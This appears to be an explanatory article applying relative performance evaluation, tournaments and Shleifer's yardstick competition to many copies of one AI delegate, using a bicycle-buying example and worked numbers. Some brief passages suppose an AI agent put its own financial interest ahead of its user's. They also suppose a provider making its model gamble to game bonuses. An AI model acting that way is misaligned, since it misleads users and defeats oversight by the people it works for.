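# Yardstick competition and relative performance evaluation among identical AI agents

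## What is compared when many people use the same AI delegate

Relative performance evaluation means judging or paying an agent by how its results compare with those of its peers. A shop that pays a bonus to its best salesperson of the month is using it. Yardstick competition applies the idea to regulated firms. A regulator sets what each firm may charge based on the costs of similar firms rather than the firm's own. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out much of the theory of relative evaluation in articles published in 1979 and 1982, and Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition in 1985. Both wrote about people and firms. Companies now also offer AI agents that negotiate, buy and sell for their users (AI delegates), and many of these delegates are running copies of the same model. It is natural to compare their results, but it is less clear how much of the older theory still holds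 when the peers are copies.

Suppose 1,000 people in one city each ask a copy of the same AI model to buy them a used bicycle of the same kind in the same week. The copies search the listings, write to sellers, haggle and pay. One person gets her bicycle for $180 and wants to know whether that was a good price.

### Hidden action and luck

In economic terms, the buyer is a principal, the person for whom someone else acts, and the copy is her agent. She sees the price but not whether the copy wrote to one seller or to twelve, or whether it took the first counter-offer. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that agents built on language models produce it almost automatically. The text in an agent's context window (the limited stretch of text that the model can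 take into account at one time) stays private unless the agent passes it on, and the explanation the agent gives afterwards is typically a reconstruction. The buyer therefore learns little by asking the copy whether $180 was a good price.

The buyer could read the whole exchange with the sellers, but someone who checks forty conversations about a bicycle saves little time by delegating. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that monitoring will take more time with highly capable AI agents, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale.

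Hidden action can arise even when an agent has no aversion to work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can at least in principle design an AI agent's goals so that it does not shirk. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) locates hidden action in two choices that cost money and that the principal cannot observe: which model does the work, and how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) go into it. If the provider, the company that trains the model and supplies its copies, cut the token budget of its shopping agents, the buyer would notice at most a worse price.

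So she can judge only by the result, which is partly luck. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine. A miner who works hard makes a rich find, worth $2,000, two times in three, and otherwise a poor one, worth $500; for a miner who shirks, the odds are reversed. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433, but even a miner who works hard misses the bonus one time in three.

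Luck in the bicycle market has two parts, common shocks and individual noise. A common shock is an outside influence that moves the results of all the compared agents together. For example, suppose such bicycles sold for $150 last month, and a transit strike has since raised every price in the city by $25. Individual noise is chance that affects only one deal. One buyer's copy of the agent might run into a stubborn seller, while another buyer's copy finds a student who is moving out the next morning.

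The peer average is the mean result of all the compared agents except the one under judgement, here the mean price that the other 999 people paid. Call it $175. Measured against last month's price, the buyer overpaid by $30. Measured against the peer average she overpaid by $5, and if most deals that week fell within $15 of the average, there is nothing to explain. (Leaving out her own price keeps it from pulling the standard towards itself. Among 1,000 buyers this changes the average by half a cent, among three by $1.67.)

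The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Holmström shared that year's Nobel prize, applies the same reasoning to managers. A firm's share price moves with the whole economy, so pay that depends on the share price alone rewards a manager for good luck and punishes her for bad luck. It is better to tie her pay to how the firm's share price compares with those of similar firms. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) summarizes Holmström's result as a condition that peers' output is valuable insofar as it filters out common shocks.

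### What copies share and what they do not

All 1,000 copies have the same weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds, so they also share their training and provider. "The same model" can have a looser meaning. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* separates parameter identity, which requires identical weights, from pretrain identity, which covers all models fine-tuned from one initial training run. A single product name could cover either. If the provider swaps in an updated model on Wednesday, Monday's bicycles and Friday's come from different agents. That could matter a good deal, since *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that model updates can substantially shift which products AI agents buy. A fair comparison therefore needs copies with identical weights.

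Copies can differ in nearly everything else. Buyers give them different instructions, such as "no more than $200" or "I need it by Friday". Only some copies may have a record of their user's earlier purchases or a tool that looks up past sale prices. Each faces a different seller. Some systems also let several copies read from a common memory bank, and then their prices may move together for a reason unrelated to the market.

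Even with all of this held equal, two copies will not always pay the same price. A language model usually writes by drawing each token at random from a weighted set of candidates, so one copy may open at $140 and another at $155, and the negotiations then diverge. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes similar chance effects in a competition where coding agents try to repair faults in public software. The leaderboard shows each agent's score on 58 tasks, and that score varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks, so an unchanged agent that solved 30 tasks yesterday may solve 32 today. Bargaining also involves a counterparty whose behavior varies, so the spread among bicycle prices could well be wider.

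One experiment resembles the bicycle case, but without the haggling. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers had an AI buying agent shop 1,000 times in each product category, including fitness watches and staplers, and shuffled the products' positions on the page between runs. They recorded each product's share of purchases under each model. Based on such evidence, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cautiously suggests that AI agents' purchases are more uniform than people's and may concentrate on a few products.

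Copies also tend to be wrong together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated prediction markets with 5 to 40 agents, all running the same model, and found a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. At that correlation, 40 agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The models were small, and the correlation may be different for models that people would trust with their money. If it is anywhere near as high, asking 1,000 copies what a bicycle is worth is little better than asking one. Comparing the copies will not reveal a flaw they all share, but it is a very good way to tell whether one copy's deal went differently from the rest.

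No employer or regulator has had peers as similar as copies of the same AI delegate. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the theory, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) give as typical cases traders whose results depend on one stock index and salespeople who serve similar customers in different areas. They also mention OFWAT, the British water regulator, which uses a variety of econometric models to benchmark water companies' price caps. A plain average would not do because the companies supply different territories through different pipes.

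A salesperson who falls behind a colleague may have less talent, a worse territory, less diligence or worse luck, and her manager has to guess how much each contributed. Copies of the same AI model don't differ in talent. Fleckinger and colleagues assume for simplicity that the two agents in their model are alike, and add that most of their results would hold without this assumption. The assumption is very nearly true of copies of one AI model.

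The buyers' instructions may still differ. A buyer who needed her bicycle by Friday should expect to pay more than the average, and her copy of the agent is not at fault for that. A comparison of copies therefore has to match the instructions as well as the bicycles.

### Detecting a bad result and rewarding a good one

Suppose the buyer had paid $260 while the others averaged $175. That deal should be checked for problems such as a dishonest seller, a price tool that returned nothing, or an instruction that the copy misread. Detecting bad results is the first use of a comparison. It requires comparable peers and a rough idea of how widely prices normally vary, but the copy does not need to know or care about the comparison. Some alarms will be false. If prices follow a bell curve, about 23 of 1,000 buyers will pay more than two standard deviations above the mean by chance alone.

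An alarm triggered by price also misses bad work that happened to end well. For example, a copy could buy a bicycle for $170 without comparing listings. For this reason, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on calendar scheduling and marketplace negotiation scores the outcome and the agent's diligence separately. Some agents reached reasonable outcomes through luck and fragile methods, while others negotiated diligently but achieved little.

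The second use is to reward a good result, which requires somebody who responds to the reward. Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that competition among agents is valuable only as a way to extract information. Comparing salespeople removes some of the luck from their results, so their pay follows their effort more closely. The improvement comes from the salespeople working harder because they want the pay.

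When the agents are copies of one model, it is hard to say who would respond to pay based on relative performance. Fleckinger and colleagues define relative performance evaluation as a scheme in which an agent with a given result is better off when his peer fails, and they have each agent choose his effort privately. A copy of a model keeps no wages. If buyers pay more for deals that beat the peer average and less for deals below it, the money goes to the provider, which supplied both the winning and the losing copies. The provider could use the comparison in training, but training changes the weights that all the copies share, so it also changes the group against which each copy is measured. The comparison may therefore create no incentive to improve, even if it is good at detecting problems.

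### Who can see the other 999 prices

The buyer normally sees only her own deal. She can browse current listings, but those show what sellers ask and not what they accept.

The provider is in the best position to make the comparison. If the copies run on its servers, it can know which version of the model served each user, what instructions the copy had, and the price at which the deal closed. But the comparison would call the provider's own product into question, so it has reasons to keep an unflattering result to itself.

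A marketplace where the bicycles are sold has the final price of every sale, including sales to people who haggled for themselves or used another company's model. This would allow a richer comparison if the marketplace knew which model, if any, had acted for each buyer. At present it would often have to rely on buyers' own reports, because, as Hadfield and Koh note, AI agents still lack anything like the identity and registration systems that exist for people and companies.

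A regulator could order a provider or a marketplace to hand over the figures, much as utility regulators already collect cost data from the firms they oversee. Users could also pool their results in a forum or a shared spreadsheet, but those with very good or very bad results would probably be more likely to report them, and few would know which version of the model they had used.

Anyone comparing AI agents will probably have enough copies of the same model to compare. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a small number of similar models will power many AI agents if current trends continue.

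### Existing work

Searches of scholarly archives and the web in late 2026 found no work that applies yardstick competition to copies of one AI model. Research on yardstick competition continues in other settings. *Yardstick competition and spatial spillovers of economic infrastructure* (2026), for example, studies regions of Cameroon and belongs to a literature in which central governments tie grants to local governments' relative performance.

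Several papers on AI agents address related questions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* derives the best payment rule for a principal who cannot observe the agent's choice of model and token budget, but it does not compare that agent with others. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also models one principal and one agent, and lists this among its limitations. Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* examines how many agents a designer should put on a team and how to reward them. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) draws on Holmström's work on teams and tests whether a language-model agent will spend effort on information that mainly helps a teammate.

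*Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) is the closest published work in its mathematics. It includes a contract for two agents who face a common shock and individual noise, with each agent's pay depending on both agents' output. The contract is a test case for a method of computing contracts, and it does not depend on the agents being copies. Hadfield and Koh are closest in subject. They observe that when firms use copies of the same agent, within and across firms, its mistakes are correlated and do not average out. They are concerned there with the fragility of the economy, and they cite Holmström's 1982 article only on the temptation to shirk in a team. Any application of Holmström's or Shleifer's theory to copies of one AI model is therefore an inference from models of employees, managers and regulated firms, not a published result.

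## How peer results separate an agent's effort from luck

The bicycle buyer compared her $180 price with the $175 that other people paid. The transit strike had raised everyone's price, so the comparison removed its effect from her judgement. The economic theory behind this comparison is mostly about pay, and it starts with a single worker who has no peers.

### When extra information belongs in a contract

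Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) considers a principal who sees an outcome, such as a profit, but not the agent's action, and who must decide how much of the outcome to pay him. The agent dislikes both effort and risk. If he did not mind risk, the principal could let him keep the whole outcome in return for a fixed fee, and he would work exactly as hard as was worthwhile. A risk-averse agent would want extra money for carrying that much risk, so the principal must compromise between insuring him, which weakens his reason to work, and exposing him to luck, which costs her money. In Holmström's numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. Under the best contract based on running time alone, he puts in half the effort that the principal would choose if she could observe it.

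Now suppose that both of them can also see a signal y. Write f(x, y; a) for the probability of x and y occurring together when the agent takes action a. The signal adds nothing if this function splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action then appears only alongside x, so once the principal knows x, the chance of any particular y is the same whatever the agent did. Statisticians call such an x a sufficient statistic. Holmström proved that a contract using y can make both parties better off if and only if x is not a sufficient statistic, a result known as the informativeness principle. Steven Shavell independently proved part of this result, that every informative signal has value.

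A signal can be informative without measuring effort. The repairman's machine might also fail because of a component he does not look after. If an inspection shows which part broke, he should be paid more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. The inspection helps because it explains some of the running time.

Insurance gives an example of a useless signal. Suppose good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss gives no further information about the locks. Holmström (2016) says in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the policyholder should then pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest.

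Holmström showed that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it costs nothing to obtain, although it makes pay more random. The principal can make pay depend on the signal only slightly. The harm from a small gamble to a risk-averse person shrinks faster than the gamble itself, so some gain in incentives remains. That gain may be tiny, and the proposition gives no way to calculate it. It can also vanish if the principal must use a simple contract, such as one in which pay rises linearly with the result.

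When information is expensive, the principal can wait and look for it only after a bad outcome. Holmström showed that this still has some value. The bicycle buyer, for example, could ask what other people paid only if her own price looked high.

### Peers as a source of information

*Moral Hazard in Teams* extended the principle to many agents in 1982. A colleague's result is one more signal, though not a measure of what the agent did. If the same luck affected both of them, the colleague's result explains part of the agent's result, much as the inspection explains part of the running time.

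Rauba and colleagues' gold miner example can show how much comparing peers is worth. The $100 bonus for a rich find was just enough to make the miner work hard. Hard work raises his chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three, so the bonus costs his employer $66.67 on average. Now suppose he has a neighbor with the same odds who also works hard, and the employer pays the bonus only if the miner makes a rich find and the neighbor makes a poor one. Fleckinger and colleagues derive the bonus required when the employer can reward agents but not fine them. With these odds it is $300, because the miner now collects less often. If the two finds are independent, he collects two times in nine, so the average cost is still $66.67 and the employer gains nothing by making the miners compete.

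Suppose instead that both mines lie on one vein, which raises the chance of two rich finds and the chance of two poor finds by ten percentage points each. Hard work still raises the miner's chance of collecting by about 11 percentage points, so a $300 payment is still enough to motivate him. But he now collects it only 12.2% of the time, so the average cost falls to $36.67.

The employer saves money because comparing the miners gives her better evidence of who worked. On its own, a rich find is twice as likely from a miner who works as from one who shirks. It is eleven times as likely when a working neighbor makes a poor find, but only about 1.7 times as likely when that neighbor also makes a rich one, since a rich vein could explain both.

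This is what Holmström meant when he wrote that competition "per se is worthless". With risk-averse agents, competition that carries no information does harm. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, prove this by constructing a better contract. Suppose a worker's satisfaction is the square root of his pay. For a given output he receives $400 or $100, at even odds, depending on the result of a colleague whose luck is unrelated to his own. His average satisfaction is (20 + 10)/2 = 15, which a guaranteed $225 would also give him. The gamble costs the employer $250 on average. If she replaces the gamble at every output level with a guaranteed payment that gives him the same satisfaction, he has the same incentive to work and she saves an average of $25 at this level.

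Holmström argues that tying a manager's pay to a colleague's result can help remove the effect of things the manager doesn't control. The manager's own result already depends on those things, and any measure correlated with them can help filter them out. This is his reply to the objection that such pay seems to break the accounting rule that managers should answer only for what they control. He also warns that comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation.

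### How much luck the peer average removes

Suppose each of n agents produces a result

xᵢ = aᵢ + c + eᵢ

where aᵢ is the contribution of agent i's action, c is the common shock and eᵢ is the individual noise. For the bicycles, x could be the number of dollars a copy saved compared with some reference price, and the transit strike would be part of c. Let the common shock have variance t² and each agent's noise variance s². (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars.) If the shock and the noises are all independent, luck gives the raw result a variance of t² + s².

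The peer average contains the whole of c, plus the mean of n − 1 separate noises, which has a variance of s²/(n − 1). Subtracting the peer average from the agent's result therefore removes the common shock completely, but it adds the peers' noise to his own. The variance due to luck becomes

s² + s²/(n − 1) = s² · n/(n − 1)

If t = $30, s = $10 and n = 101, each agent has 100 peers and its raw result has a variance of 900 + 100 = 1,000, or a standard deviation of $31.62. Subtracting the peers' average result cuts the variance by about 90%, to 100 × 101/100 = 101, and the standard deviation to $10.05.

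It is not always wise to subtract the whole peer average. With a single peer and a mild common shock of t = $5, the raw variance is 125, and the subtraction would raise it to 200, because the peer's noise is larger than the shock it removes. The principal can instead subtract a fraction w of the peer average, which leaves a variance of

(1 − w)² · t² + s² + w² · s²/(n − 1)

A small w leaves much of the common shock in place, and a large w lets in more of the peers' noise. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, that is, where (1 − w) · t² = w · s²/(n − 1). Solving for w gives the best weight:

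w = t² / (t² + s²/(n − 1))

With the mild shock and a single peer, w is 25/125 = 0.2, and the variance falls slightly, from 125 to 120. With t = $30 and 100 peers, w is 900/901, so close to 1 that the principal may as well subtract the whole average. The figures for various numbers of agents, with t = $30 and s = $10, are as follows.

| Agents (n) | Variance after subtracting the whole peer average | Best weight w | Variance with the best weight |
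|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.900 | 190 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.947 | 147.4 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.978 | 119.6 |
| 11 | 110 | 0.989 | 109.9 |
| 101 | 101 | 0.999 | 101.0 |
| 1,001 | 100.1 | 0.9999 | 100.1 |

Comparing the agent with one peer removes most of the luck from its result, and using ten peers removes nearly all the luck that such comparisons can remove. Going from 100 peers to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation by less than five cents. No number of peers can bring the variance below 100, because that much comes from the agent's own luck. To reduce that remaining variance, the buyer would need more results from her own agent, for example from several purchases.

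The lower variance allows the principal to give stronger incentives. An agent can't change his peers' average by working harder, so an extra dollar of output earns him the same whatever w is, and the principal can choose w purely to reduce his risk. In the textbook case, pay rises linearly with the adjusted result, luck is normally distributed, the agent has constant risk aversion r, and the monetary cost of his effort a is k · a²/2. His optimal share of each extra dollar is then 1/(1 + r · k · variance). If r · k is 0.01, he gets about 9 cents when the variance is 1,000 and about 50 cents when it is 101.

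### When the average carries all the information

A principal with 100 peer results could look at more than their mean. She could also consider the median, the highest result or the spread. If the noise follows a bell curve with a known variance, none of this would help her. Under a bell curve, the probability of the peers' results depends on c only through the sum of the squares (xⱼ − aⱼ − c)². Multiplied out, that is

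Σ(xⱼ − aⱼ)² − 2c · Σ(xⱼ − aⱼ) + (n − 1) · c²

The common shock c appears together with the data only in the middle term, and the data enter that term only as a sum. The peers' average result, combined with the actions expected of them, therefore contains all the information about c that their individual results can provide.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that as the number of agents grows, the average result converges on a value that reveals the common shock, even without a bell curve. In their example, the average exam score in a large class shows how hard the test was.

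The mean can be a poor estimate of the shared shock when peers are few or differ from one another. If one copy overpays by $1,000, the average of 100 peers moves by $10, as much as the standard deviation of individual luck, while the median barely moves. If the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range, the highest and lowest results contain all the available information about the shock, and the mean loses some of it. If some agents' results are steadier than others', the steadier results should get more weight. If the transit strike adds $40 to prices downtown but $10 at the edge of the city, a citywide average makes the downtown copies look worse than they are.

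The model also assumes that one agent's action does not affect another's result, which is doubtful for 1,000 copies trying to buy the same bicycles in one city. Fleckinger and colleagues study a similar case in which two retailers sell the same product, so that one retailer's effort takes customers from the other. Relative pay suits this case even if the two have no luck in common, because one retailer's poor sales are a sign that the other worked hard. But rewarding that kind of effort would be a mistake for bicycle buyers as a group, because a copy that takes a cheap bicycle from another copy does not lower the average price they pay.

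### Paying by rank

Many organizations rank people instead of calculating averages. For example, they promote one of five candidates or give a prize to the best salesperson. Economists call this a rank-order tournament if the reward depends only on an agent's place and not on the margin.

Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Multi-Agent Models of Moral Hazard*, work through a tournament with two players. Agent 1 wins if his output, a₁ + e₁, is greater than his rival's, a₂ + e₂. A common shock would add the same amount to both outputs and cancel. Taking his rival's effort as fixed, he works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes times the resulting increase in his chance of winning. Suppose again that the noise follows a bell curve with s = $10. When the two are level, an extra dollar of output raises an agent's chance of winning by about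 2.8 percentage points. A prize gap of about $35 therefore makes an extra dollar of output worth a dollar to him, as it would be if he kept everything he produced.

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen began the study of such tournaments in 1981. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1982) summarizes their finding that the best tournament for two workers is equivalent to the best individual contract if neither worker minds risk. If the workers are risk-averse and the common shock is large enough, they do better in a tournament than under a linear piece rate.

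Green and Stokey compared tournaments with individual contracts of any shape, for any number of identical agents. If there is no common shock, individual contracts are better, because ranking only adds the rivals' luck to the agent's own. If the common shock varies enough, tournaments are better. An agent's result then reveals so little about effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage, which provides no incentive. The shock does not affect the tournament because it does not change anyone's rank.

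Ranking discards the size of the gaps between results, so an agent that wins by $1 gets the same prize as one that wins by $100. This loss of information is serious with two agents, but Green and Stokey prove that it disappears as the group grows. In a group of 1,000, an agent's place shows quite precisely how good its result was once the common shock is removed. With a separate prize for each place, the tournament can imitate any contract based on that corrected result. The principal then does as well as if she could observe the shock, although she still cannot observe effort.

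Nalebuff and Stiglitz are more optimistic than Green and Stokey. They find that with many contestants, a well-designed contest can often come close to the outcome that would be possible if effort were visible. In their model, penalizing the worst performer in a large group also works better than rewarding the best. The results may differ partly because Green and Stokey assume that an agent's satisfaction has a lower and an upper limit, which rules out very severe penalties.

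A tournament has a clear advantage over the weighted peer average when the principal doesn't know how much the market might move. The principal needs to know t² and s² to calculate w, but the best tournament, as Green and Stokey show, is the same whatever the distribution of the common shock. It may also be easier to see which of two results is better than to measure either.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz add that contests adjust to new conditions without anyone rewriting the rules. If a new tool makes everyone more productive, everyone works harder for the same prizes. They also find that requiring the winner to lead by a minimum margin usually helps.

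Rank alone would be much less useful to the bicycle buyer. Somebody pays the highest price every week, so she could not tell from coming last whether anything had gone wrong. She would need to know how much more she paid than the others did.

### Why the agents have to choose separately

All of these results assume that the agents choose their actions separately. Formally, their choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own action. The principal can work out in advance what actions the peers will take under a given contract. If their average result is then higher or lower than expected, the cause must be luck.

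Suppose the two miners' employer replaces the bonuses with a single $200 prize for the better find and tosses a coin if the finds are equally good. The earlier $100 bonus was just enough to make a miner work, which implies that hard work costs him $33.33. If both miners work, each wins half the time and is left with $100 − $33.33 = $66.67 on average. A miner who shirks while his neighbor works wins only one time in three, which also leaves him with $66.67 on average, so he gains nothing by shirking. But if both shirk, each still wins half the time and keeps the full $100. Both would prefer this, so the tournament works only because neither can control the other's choice. Fleckinger and colleagues warn that agents have more to gain from colluding under relative pay, and show that collective pay can be the better choice when agents can collude.

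Copies of one AI model can behave alike without colluding. If the provider's training makes the model accept the first counter-offer, or the provider cuts the token budget for all its shopping agents, every copy changes at once. Suppose each copy then saves its user $20 less than before. With 100 peers and a weight of 900/901, the buyer's adjusted result falls by only $20/901, or about two cents, because the loss affects the peers' results exactly as a rise in the market price of bicycles would. If only her own copy had changed, her adjusted result would have fallen by the full $20.

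The model can be adjusted for this by writing each copy's action as aᵢ = m + dᵢ, where m is what all the copies do because they are the same model, and dᵢ is what copy i does differently because of its instructions, its memory or the random choice of words. Subtracting the peer average removes both m and c, leaving dᵢ minus the average of the peers' differences, plus noise. The theory of relative performance evaluation therefore applies in full to dᵢ, but it assumes that the principal already knows m.

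## Shleifer's price rule and why it gives copies of one model no incentive

Comparing copies of a model cancels m, the behavior they all share, so the comparison cannot show whether the model bargains well. Yardstick competition seems more promising because it is meant to make firms improve even when the regulator does not know how good they could be.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, considers monopolies whose prices a regulator sets, such as local water companies. If the regulator lets each company charge what its service costs, a company that saves a dollar has to lower its price by a dollar, so it has little incentive to save. Shleifer proposes basing each company's price on the costs of other, identical companies.

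### How the rule works

The algebra below is a reconstruction of the mechanism, with invented numbers. A company supplies water at a cost of c dollars per unit, and can lower c by investing in better pumps and pipes. It must spend a total of R(c) to reach unit cost c, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Customers in its town buy q(p) units at price p.

Consider first what a regulator who knew everything would want. Customers should buy another unit whenever it is worth more to them than it costs to supply, so the price should equal c. Sales at that price leave nothing to pay for the investment, so the regulator covers R(c) with a lump sum. Lowering c a little saves money on each of the q units sold, and the investment is worthwhile until the cost of the next small reduction equals that saving:

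−R′(c) = q(c)

Call the solution c\*. A real regulator cannot calculate it because she does not know R. She can, however, see what each company's unit cost turned out to be and what the company spent to reach it. Under the yardstick rule she gives company i

- a price pᵢ equal to the average unit cost of all the other companies, and
- a lump sum Tᵢ equal to the other companies' average spending on R.

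The company's profit is then

(pᵢ − cᵢ) · q(pᵢ) + Tᵢ − R(cᵢ)

The company has no influence over pᵢ or Tᵢ, so it keeps every dollar it saves. It invests until −R′(cᵢ) = q(pᵢ).

This condition also means that all the companies choose the same unit cost. Suppose one company had a higher cost than another. Its price leaves out its own high cost, so its price would be the lower of the two and it would sell more water. It would therefore gain more from each reduction in unit cost and would have chosen the lower cost, which contradicts the assumption. With equal costs, pᵢ equals c and the condition becomes −R′(c) = q(c), so every company chooses c\*, as the regulator wanted.

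For example, let unit cost be $10 without investment, let R(c) be 10 · (10 − c)² thousand dollars, and let each town buy 110 − 5p thousand units. If no company invests, each receives a price of $10 and no lump sum. If one company then spends $90,000 to reach a unit cost of $7, it earns $3 on each of 60,000 units, a profit of $90,000 after the investment. The others can do the same. Once all of them have reached $7, each does best by cutting its unit cost to $6.25, then to about $6.06, and so on until costs settle at $6, which is c\*. Each company now spends $160,000 and gets $160,000 back.

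A company with a unit cost of $5 or $7 would lose $10,000, and one that stayed at $10 would lose $160,000. The regulator has to be willing to let that loss happen.

If the regulator has no public money for lump sums, she can set each company's price at the other companies' average total cost per unit, including the investment. According to *技術選択とヤードスティック競争* ("Technology choice and yardstick competition"), a Japanese student paper on Shleifer's model, this gives the best possible result when each company must cover its costs from its own revenue. In the example, unit cost would be about $6.57 and the price $8.29.

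### Adjusting for differences between firms

Real companies are not identical, but Shleifer shows that the mechanism also works for companies that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The regulator can, for example, estimate how cost varies with the difference and adjust each company's price to match. Suppose the other companies' costs rise by 50 cents a unit for every 100 meters they pump water uphill. They pump it 100 meters on average, and their average cost is $6 a unit. A company that pumps it 300 meters should then receive $7 a unit.

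Shleifer's own example is Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, which pays hospitals by diagnosis group, a method he describes as very similar to his scheme. The adjustment has to be based on something the firm cannot easily change, or the firm may change it to get a better price.

The bicycle purchases allow the same kind of correction. With 1,000 results, an analyst could estimate how much more buyers pay when they need a bicycle by Friday, and adjust for that when comparing buyers. The analyst could not estimate the effect of the AI model this way, because all 1,000 buyers used the same model.

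### One decision-maker for every firm

Now suppose that one manager sets c for all the water companies and chooses the same value everywhere. The average cost of the other companies is then c, and their average spending is R(c). Each company's profit is

(c − c) · q(c) + R(c) − R(c) = 0

This is true for every c. If the manager invests nothing, the companies have a unit cost of $10, receive a price of $10 and break even. If she invests $160,000 in each town, both the unit cost and the price fall to $6, and the companies again break even. The rule is now equivalent to the one Shleifer wanted to replace, in which each company recovers its own costs.

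Each town loses $120,000 if the manager doesn't invest. At a price of $6, customers in each town value their water at $640,000 more than they pay for it, and taxpayers contribute $160,000, which leaves a net gain of $480,000. At $10, the customers' gain is only $360,000 and taxpayers contribute nothing.

The manager has no reason to prefer $10 either. But improvements take attention and disrupt other work, and the regulator may not reimburse all of that. If any of it goes unreimbursed, the manager is better off making no improvements.

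She also cannot profit by making the companies unequal. Suppose she has two and leaves one with a unit cost of $10 while cutting the other's to $6. The efficient company earns $4 on each of 60,000 units, while the inefficient one loses $4 on each of 80,000. The lump sums exactly cover what she spent, so she loses $80,000 overall.

A provider that runs one model in every copy is in the manager's position. Suppose a buyers' association sets the fee for each purchase equal to the computing cost of the other copies' purchases. The provider could double or halve the tokens its model uses, and the fee would rise or fall accordingly. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian note a similar effect in human organizations, arguing that governments may be able to commit to weaker incentives than firms can, partly because government operation makes yardstick comparisons more difficult.

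### The effect of collusion without an agreement

Separate water companies could also agree to stay at $10, but the agreement would be fragile because any one of them could make $90,000 by secretly cutting its cost to $7. They would need to detect and punish cheating, and a competition authority might discover the agreement. Experiments can test how often people manage to collude under such rules.

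Copies of one model have none of these difficulties. A copy cannot undercut the others by following a better policy, because they all follow the same one. If the provider improves that policy, the standard improves by the same amount at the same time. The outcome is the same as under a perfectly enforced agreement, although the copies never intended to coordinate. They also never communicated, so an investigator would find no messages between them.

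*Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 1999 working paper; journal version 2002) studies how a regulator should design a yardstick if she expects firms to collude. It assumes that firms make their secret agreement before they receive their private information and cannot communicate afterwards. The regulator's best response is to give highly productive firms stronger incentives, and unproductive firms weaker ones, than she would if collusion were impossible.

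Tangerås finds that under his assumptions collusion between firms remains costly even when their private information is nearly perfectly correlated. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort had found that this cost disappears as the correlation becomes perfect. Their result is what one might expect, since the regulator learns more from comparing firms that are more alike.

The timing in his model resembles that of AI delegates. Training fixes the policy before any copy meets its seller, and the copies need no contact after that. But his remedy probably does not carry over. Collusion between separate firms requires each firm's consent, and because each has its own profits, a regulator can try to make the agreement unattractive to some of them. A provider does not need its copies' consent, so a regulator who compares them is dealing with a single firm.

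### Pay relative to the peer average

The same thing happens when buyers use comparisons to set pay. What follows is a derivation made here, not a published result, though it requires only arithmetic. Let S be the sum of all n results. The average of copy i's peers is (S − xᵢ)/(n − 1), so the copy's deviation from its peers is

Dᵢ = xᵢ − (S − xᵢ)/(n − 1)

Adding the deviations of all n copies gives

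S − (nS − S)/(n − 1) = S − S = 0

Suppose each of the 1,000 bicycle buyers pays the provider $1 plus a tenth of her copy's deviation. A buyer whose copy saved $20 more than its peers pays $3, and one whose copy saved $5 less pays 50 cents. The provider receives $1,000 in total whether the copies save their users an average of $50 or $5.

If the provider could raise the average saving from $5 to $50 by spending another 50 cents per copy on computing, the buyers would gain $45,000. The provider would spend $500 and earn nothing extra. A profit-maximizing company would leave the model as it was or look for computing it could cut.

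Subtracting slightly less than the whole peer average hardly helps. With the market risks used earlier (t = $30 and s = $10), the weight that best removes luck subtracts all but about 0.01% of the peer average. The $45 improvement would then earn the provider 50 cents in total. Prizes for the best copies fail for a similar reason, because the provider supplies all the contestants and so collects every prize whether or not it improves the model.

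The provider's total can change if buyers pay bonuses for above-average results but make no deductions for below-average ones. The provider could then gain by making its model gamble, even if average savings fall. Suppose half the copies save $100 and the other half save nothing, instead of all of them saving $50. The average is the same, but the bonuses now come to about $2,500. If the successful half saved only $60, the average would fall to $30, but the provider would still collect about $1,500 in bonuses.

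### Who could respond to a reward

Relative pay could influence the copy, the user or the provider.

Kolt (2026), in the final version of *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives can be readily applied to AI agents themselves. Pay for performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to give an agent a financial interest, but the agent might then put that interest ahead of its user's.

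Kolt also argues that such incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who harms shareholders is often disloyal, but an AI customer service agent that gives a wrong answer about company policy may have met a situation unlike its training data. Such agents, in his words, "lack competence, not motivation", so a bonus would not teach the bicycle buyer's copy to recognize a bluff.

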